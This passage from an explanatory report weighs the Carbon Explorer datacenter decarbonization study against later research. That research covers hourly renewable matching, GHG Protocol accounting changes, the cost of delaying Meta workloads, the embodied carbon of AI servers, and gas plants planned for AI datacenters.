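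Carbon Explorer's designs are closest to this strict case. Its coverage figure includes only clean power that the company paid for. Carbon Explorer also counts the carbon from building every wind and solar farm, which makes sense only if the farms are new. So WattTime's objection applies less to these designs than to a company that reaches the same coverage by buying certificates from old dams.

Other models give more mixed results. NYU Tandon reports that in Giovanniello and Mallapragada's Texas study, matching 80–90% of hourly demand kept much of the emissions benefit at a lower cost. This fits Carbon Explorer's finding that the last few percent can cost more than they are worth. But where laws already required a large share of renewable power, annual matching cut emissions nearly as much as hourly matching and cost far less.

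*System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies*, a report by the US electricity research institute EPRI, also finds that 24/7 purchasing can reduce emissions, depending on policy, region and technology. It warns that a grid's historical emissions figures can differ greatly from the long-run effect of a purchase, because the purchase changes which plants others build. Carbon Explorer relies on such historical data, so the savings it calculates for a site are not a forecast of savings for the grid.

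WattTime goes further and argues that companies should not have to buy locally. In *Impact Accounting and Hourly Matching*, it estimates that buying renewable power around the world could cut emissions 4.7 times as much as local hourly matching, with much of the money moving from the United States and Europe to poorer countries. WattTime advocates this method, and buying power elsewhere would not reduce the gas and coal that a datacenter's own grid burns at night.

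The evidence for hourly matching is therefore strongest when a company pays for new plants on its own grid, especially where the law does not already require much renewable power. It is much weaker when a company matches its hourly electricity use with power from existing plants.

### The accounting rules under revision

Companies' claims depend on the rules for reporting emissions, and the most widely used are those of the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol. Its Scope 2 rules, which cover purchased electricity, require two figures. One uses the local grid's average emissions. The other, the market-based figure, reflects the company's contracts and certificates and allows annual matching.

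In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed that large organizations match their electricity use hour by hour with certificates from plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. Smaller organizations could keep matching annually, and a legacy clause would protect existing long-term contracts. The proposal drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for hourly matching, particularly among companies and industry groups. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so the low support reflects the views of those who would have to comply more than the strength of the evidence.

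Some opponents said the change would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Others thought it too weak without a rule requiring the power to come from new plants. WattTime made this argument in its complaint, citing Google and Amazon contracts for power from existing plants. Alexander Bassen, who chairs the GHG Protocol's standards board, replied in August 2026 that the working group would consider the issue.

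The board may try to satisfy both camps. In an informal poll at a July 2026 meeting, summarized in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a large majority supported developing two market-based figures. One would follow the "three pillars" approach, in which power must come from new plants, in the right place and at the right time. The other would keep annual matching with wide or no geographic limits, to attract as many buyers as possible. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) expects another public consultation in the second quarter of 2027.

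Some companies may have to disclose how closely renewable generation matches their electricity use each hour. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate goals, will require this of major energy users, according to Wright (2026) in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*.

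## How later research and AI datacenters tested its assumptions

Carbon Explorer's best designs rely on the generous assumptions that 40% of a site's work can wait up to a day without drawbacks, that making extra servers emits little carbon, and that operators can build as much wind, solar and storage as the designs require. Research since 2023 suggests that delaying work has drawbacks, and that extra servers save carbon only if operators can cut their power when they are idle. AI companies are also expanding faster than they can get clean power, and many plan to rely on gas.

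### The cost of making work wait

The 40% figure came from Google. Several of Carbon Explorer's authors later joined a study of Meta's workloads, *Carbon Responder* (Xing, Acun and colleagues, 2023), with Lee as last author. *Carbon Responder* puts the share of work that can wait at 30–40% for Google but only 20–30% for Meta. It also cites Carbon Explorer among the studies that assume work can be delayed without penalty.

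Carbon Responder estimates how much delay harms four Meta services. One is a data pipeline, whose jobs have deadlines of one, two, four or eight hours, or none. Another is AI training, which has no deadline, so Carbon Responder counts the time jobs spend waiting. The other two answer users in real time, so they can't postpone an answer, but they can run on less power and respond more slowly.

To compare these losses, Xing and colleagues converted each one into an equivalent loss of power capacity. A 4% loss means that the services perform as badly as if Meta had taken away 4% of the power assigned to them. The program then chooses hourly changes in power that minimize

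λC + CF

where C is the total performance loss, CF is the change in carbon emissions (negative when emissions fall), and λ sets how much weight performance gets.

With carbon data from California's grid in 2021, this cut operational carbon by 4.6%, for a performance loss equal to 4% of power capacity. The services contributed very unequally:

| Service | Cut in carbon | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|
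| First real-time service | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Second real-time service | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| AI training | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Data pipeline | 0.3% | 0.3% |

About two-thirds of the carbon saving came from giving real-time services less power, which made users wait longer. Moving jobs to cleaner hours, which is all that Carbon Explorer's scheduler does, saved only about 1.5%. AI training gave by far the largest carbon cut for each point of lost performance, at six points, compared with one point or less for the other services.

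The savings were small partly because the carbon intensity of California's grid did not vary enough. Xing and colleagues used the carbon intensity of the marginal power plant, the one that raises or lowers its output when demand changes. At its lowest, this was still 66% of its peak, so moving a kilowatt-hour from the worst hour to the best avoided only about a third of its emissions. Carbon Explorer instead moves work to hours when the company's own wind and solar farms have surplus power, so each kilowatt-hour moved avoids much more carbon. The two sets of savings aren't comparable, but the drawbacks of delaying work would apply to both.

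Carbon Responder is also a simulation. To keep current data confidential, Xing and colleagues used published measurements of an older Meta system to link power and response time for the real-time services. They concede that the carbon benefit "may be modest today" but expect it to grow as solar power makes the grid more variable.

They also looked at how to persuade teams inside a company to take part. In one scheme, every team gives up the same share of its power capacity and earns some back by cutting carbon. This is fairer than a central plan that takes the most capacity from the services whose performance suffers least, but it saves less carbon for the same loss of performance.

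Niewenhuis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about delay by simulating individual tasks. In one of their examples, a datacenter with three servers postpones five tasks to the same period of clean power. Only three can start, and one server then fails, so just two of the five run while the power is clean. In their full simulations, postponing work cut carbon by only 7%, compared with up to 28% for batteries.

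### How flexible AI work is

AI datacenters may have much more or much less flexible work than the sites Acun and colleagues studied, depending on whether they train models or run them. Training draws high, steady power for long periods, apart from brief dips when the system saves its progress. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, follows users' daily routines and peaks in business hours. Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026) report in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* that inference can account for up to 90% of the energy a heavily used model consumes over its life. Companies often build a site for only one of the two, so a single 40% figure suits neither kind of site well. A training site could in principle postpone most of its work, while a site serving chatbot users could postpone very little.

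Philip Colangelo and colleagues tested this on working hardware in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025). In Phoenix, Arizona, they cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) by 25% for three hours during peak demand on the grid. The jobs still met their performance guarantees. But the cluster was far smaller than a 20 MW site, and a few three-hour cuts are much less demanding than moving work every day.

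Getting connected to the grid sooner is now another reason for operators to be flexible. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, cite an analysis in which the US grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if it could curtail just 0.25%. Cuts that small would help the grid through the hours when supply is tightest but would barely change a datacenter's carbon footprint.

MIT Climate's *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (2025) raises the possibility that flexibility might even increase emissions. For example, a datacenter that moves work to the hours when electricity is cheapest may keep a coal plant from reducing its output.

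### The carbon and cost of an extra AI server

By Carbon Explorer's figures, an extra 200-watt server has to run postponed work for almost five hours a day to offset the carbon emitted in making it. Making an AI server emits more carbon, but the server also draws far more power, so it can shift more electricity use with each hour of postponed work.

To use round, illustrative numbers, suppose an AI server draws 10 kW and manufacturing it emits 8.6 tonnes of carbon, ten times as much as the older server. To offset that over five years, it has to save about 1.7 tonnes a year, which means shifting about 3,500 kWh a year away from gas power. At 10 kW, that takes just under an hour a day. Manufacturing would have to emit about 43 tonnes for the requirement to return to five hours a day.

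A shorter server life makes the target harder to reach. Carbon Explorer assumes that servers last five years, but Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon Connect*, put the typical life at three. With a three-year life, the AI server would need about 1.6 hours of postponed work a day, and the older server would need about eight.

Both calculations use Carbon Explorer's assumption that an idle server draws no power. Xing and colleagues put idle power at about half of a server's total power, which can eliminate the saving.

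For example, a site might have 100 servers that each draw 10 kW around the clock, with surplus solar power for 12 hours a day and gas power for the other 12. Suppose the operator adds one server and moves one server's nighttime work to the day. At night, 99 servers are busy and two are idle at 5 kW each, so the site still draws 1,000 kW and burns as much gas as before. If the operator could switch off the two idle servers, the site would use 120 kWh less gas power each night.

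This site needs energy proportionality, meaning that a machine's power use rises and falls with its workload. Lee and colleagues say that decades of work have made ordinary processors more energy proportional, but that GPUs and large memory systems still need better designs. Niewenhuis and colleagues found that cutting the number of servers to the minimum a workload needs could reduce carbon by up to 35%, far more than postponing work did. Carbon Explorer advises the opposite, adding servers to handle extra work at noon.

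The carbon emitted in making AI hardware is also hard to estimate. In a 2024 podcast from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, *Why AI Consumes So Much Energy*, Lee said that a chip's embodied carbon rises roughly with its area and that memory is one of the largest sources in a datacenter. But chip companies' accounting methods are still too immature for reliable comparisons. Cleaner electricity would remove only part of these emissions, because chip factories also release gases that are harder to eliminate.

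Idle accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run AI, also cost money, which Carbon Explorer does not count. Building a datacenter in Virginia costs $11–12 million per MW, according to Song and colleagues. If a 20 MW site needed 40% more server capacity, as in the four-hour example, the extra 8 MW would cost about $90 million to build, not including the chips. Newer chips soon outperform older ones, so chips left idle when solar power is short lose much of their most valuable years. A company that included these costs would probably buy fewer spare servers than Carbon Explorer recommends.

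### A supercomputer with its own wind and solar

Irion and colleagues designed on-site wind, solar and battery systems for Houston and Berkeley using the power records of Perlmutter, a supercomputer in Berkeley that drew an average of 1.62 MW. They did not allow any work to be delayed.

The last column of this table adds the equipment's embodied carbon to 20 years of emissions from grid power, calculated from their figures.

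| Site | Wind (MW) | Solar (MW) | Battery (MWh) | Coverage | Carbon over 20 years (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 113,400 |
| Houston | 9 | 8 | 22.5 | 91.8% | 23,400 |
| Houston | 12 | 12 | 52.5 | 99.1% | 16,800 |
| Houston | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100% | 39,500 |
| Berkeley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 68,100 |
| Berkeley | 0 | 12 | 37.5 | 91.9% | 19,600 |
| Berkeley | 9 | 12 | 52.5 | 99.6% | 14,500 |
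| Berkeley | 30 | 40 | 60 | 99.95% | 39,500 |

In both cities, total emissions are lowest when coverage is just above 99%, and reaching 100% more than doubles them. This result, from more detailed weather and equipment models, supports Carbon Explorer's main finding. The totals exclude emissions from replacing equipment. Replacing each battery once would add about 3,300 tonnes to the best design in each city, but those designs would still have the lowest totals.

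The problem is how much equipment these designs need. The best Houston design has 24 MW of wind and solar, about 15 times its average demand of 1.62 MW, plus 32 hours of storage. Huang and colleagues report that developers are now designing AI campuses that need a gigawatt or more. At Houston's proportions, a 1 GW campus would need about 15 GW of wind and solar and 32,000 MWh of storage. The wind and solar would equal about two-thirds of the 22 GW in renewable investments that Acun and colleagues counted for Amazon, Meta and Google combined, and the storage would be 18 times the largest battery Carbon Explorer recommended.

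A real campus could manage with less capacity by buying from wind or solar farms spread over a wider area, where the weather would average out, or by accepting lower coverage. In Berkeley, 92% coverage takes about half as much generating capacity per MW of demand as the best Houston design.

### What companies are building

A Harvard study published in November 2026 examined 403 of the largest US datacenters from May 2024 through April 2025. EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) reports that fossil fuels supplied about 54% of the generation attributed to them and that they used an estimated 82 terawatt-hours. That was almost 2% of all US electricity, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* (2026), and the datacenters' emissions exceeded Denmark's, according to LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US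 data center pollution* (2026).

Those figures work out to about 313 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh and an average draw of 23 MW per site, so the typical large datacenter in 2025 was still about the size Carbon Explorer assumes. The gigawatt campuses under development are more than 40 times larger.

Developers can build a datacenter in 18 to 36 months, but connecting it to the grid can take five to ten years, Song and colleagues report. New wind and solar farms also take time to build. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) projects that if datacenter demand grows faster than expected, existing gas and coal plants will supply 55–85% of the extra electricity in 2030, because companies can't add much new capacity by then. By 2035, more of the extra electricity can come from new plants because companies will have had more time to build them.

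Many developers don't want to wait, so they are planning their own gas plants. Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts at least 74 planned US gas plants dedicated to datacenters, with 143 GW of capacity, that could emit nearly 662 million tons a year. That total is roughly what the plants would emit if they all ran at full power all year. Developers may never build some of them, so the total is better read as an upper limit than a forecast.

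Other estimates are lower but still large. Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, report that these plants could put technology companies' climate goals out of reach. A broader Cornell study of datacenter growth estimates that, at the current rate, US datacenters would add 24–44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to E&E News' *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*.

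Some companies are trying designs closer to Carbon Explorer's. In 2024, Google partnered with the energy developer Intersect Power and the investment firm TPG Rise Climate to put gigawatts of datacenters next to new renewable plants and batteries.

Meta is investing in both clean power and gas. Huang and colleagues report that it is adding a 50 MW, four-hour battery beside the Sky Ranch solar farm in New Mexico. The battery will store 200 MWh, the bottom of the range that Carbon Explorer recommended for a single datacenter. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants to supply Meta's Hyperion AI datacenter. State regulators approved the plants, which have a total capacity of about 2.3 GW, in August 2025. If they ran at full power all year, they would emit almost 10 million tonnes by Carbon Explorer's figure for gas, more than a third of the Harvard total for 403 datacenters.

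### Lee's view and Carbon Connect

Lee thinks engineers know how to run datacenters on clean power but companies' current plans won't achieve it. In the 2024 podcast, Lee named the same remedies that Carbon Explorer combines and said the remaining task was to decide "what mix of these solutions we want to deploy and at what cost". Lee also argued that AI researchers should have some room to explore before energy limits constrain them.

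Before generative AI arrived in late 2022, datacenter operators had hoped to reach net zero, Lee said in a radio interview that aired in March 2025 (NPR Illinois, *How is the tech industry thinking about AI's environmental impact?*). Lee did not see how they could do so "under current infrastructure investment plans". The story covered Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and Lee held a visiting post at Google at the time.

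Much of Lee's recent work on the problem belongs to Carbon Connect, a research program he leads with David Brooks, who also co-wrote Carbon Explorer. The US National Science Foundation awarded the program $12 million in May 2024 (Wojcik, 2024, *Penn Engineering and Harvard Awarded $12 Million NSF Grant*). The program aims to standardize how the industry counts carbon, find ways to cut computing's footprint by 45% within a decade, and design hardware and operations together.

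The program's 2024 paper is mostly a research agenda, but one of its calculations is directly relevant to whether companies can build Carbon Explorer's designs. Electricity use at Google, Meta and Microsoft grew by 25% a year from 2015 to 2021, while US investment in renewable energy grew by 7%. Assuming that renewable capacity would grow by 10% a year, Lee and colleagues calculated that computing's carbon emissions would fall by 36% by 2030 if its energy use stayed at its 2020 level. With demand growing by 10–25% a year, a 45% cut would require the computing industry to adopt renewable energy 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast as the US average.

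Demand has since grown within that range. Huang and colleagues report that US datacenters used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 in 2023, an increase of about 18% a year.

The paper also proposes changes to the servers. Operators now tend to replace a whole rack at once, even if only some of its parts are out of date. Lee and colleagues would separate processors from memory so that operators could replace each on its own schedule. They would also add tamper-resistant counters, like a car's odometer, to show buyers of used parts how worn the parts were. Longer-lived parts would spread their embodied carbon over more work, which would also reduce the carbon footprint of the spare servers that scheduling needs.

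In October 2025, Lee proposed a new research center at Penn, whose goals include datacenters that adjust their energy use to help the grid. In early 2026, he called for more efficient AI models and hardware, faster investment in renewable energy, and better "power accounting and transparency", according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Here's how Penn faculty are finding ways to make AI more sustainable*. Arthur van Benthem, an economist who works on Carbon Connect, told Knowledge at Wharton that Google's and Microsoft's accounting methods give much more conservative estimates of carbon savings than Amazon's and Meta's.
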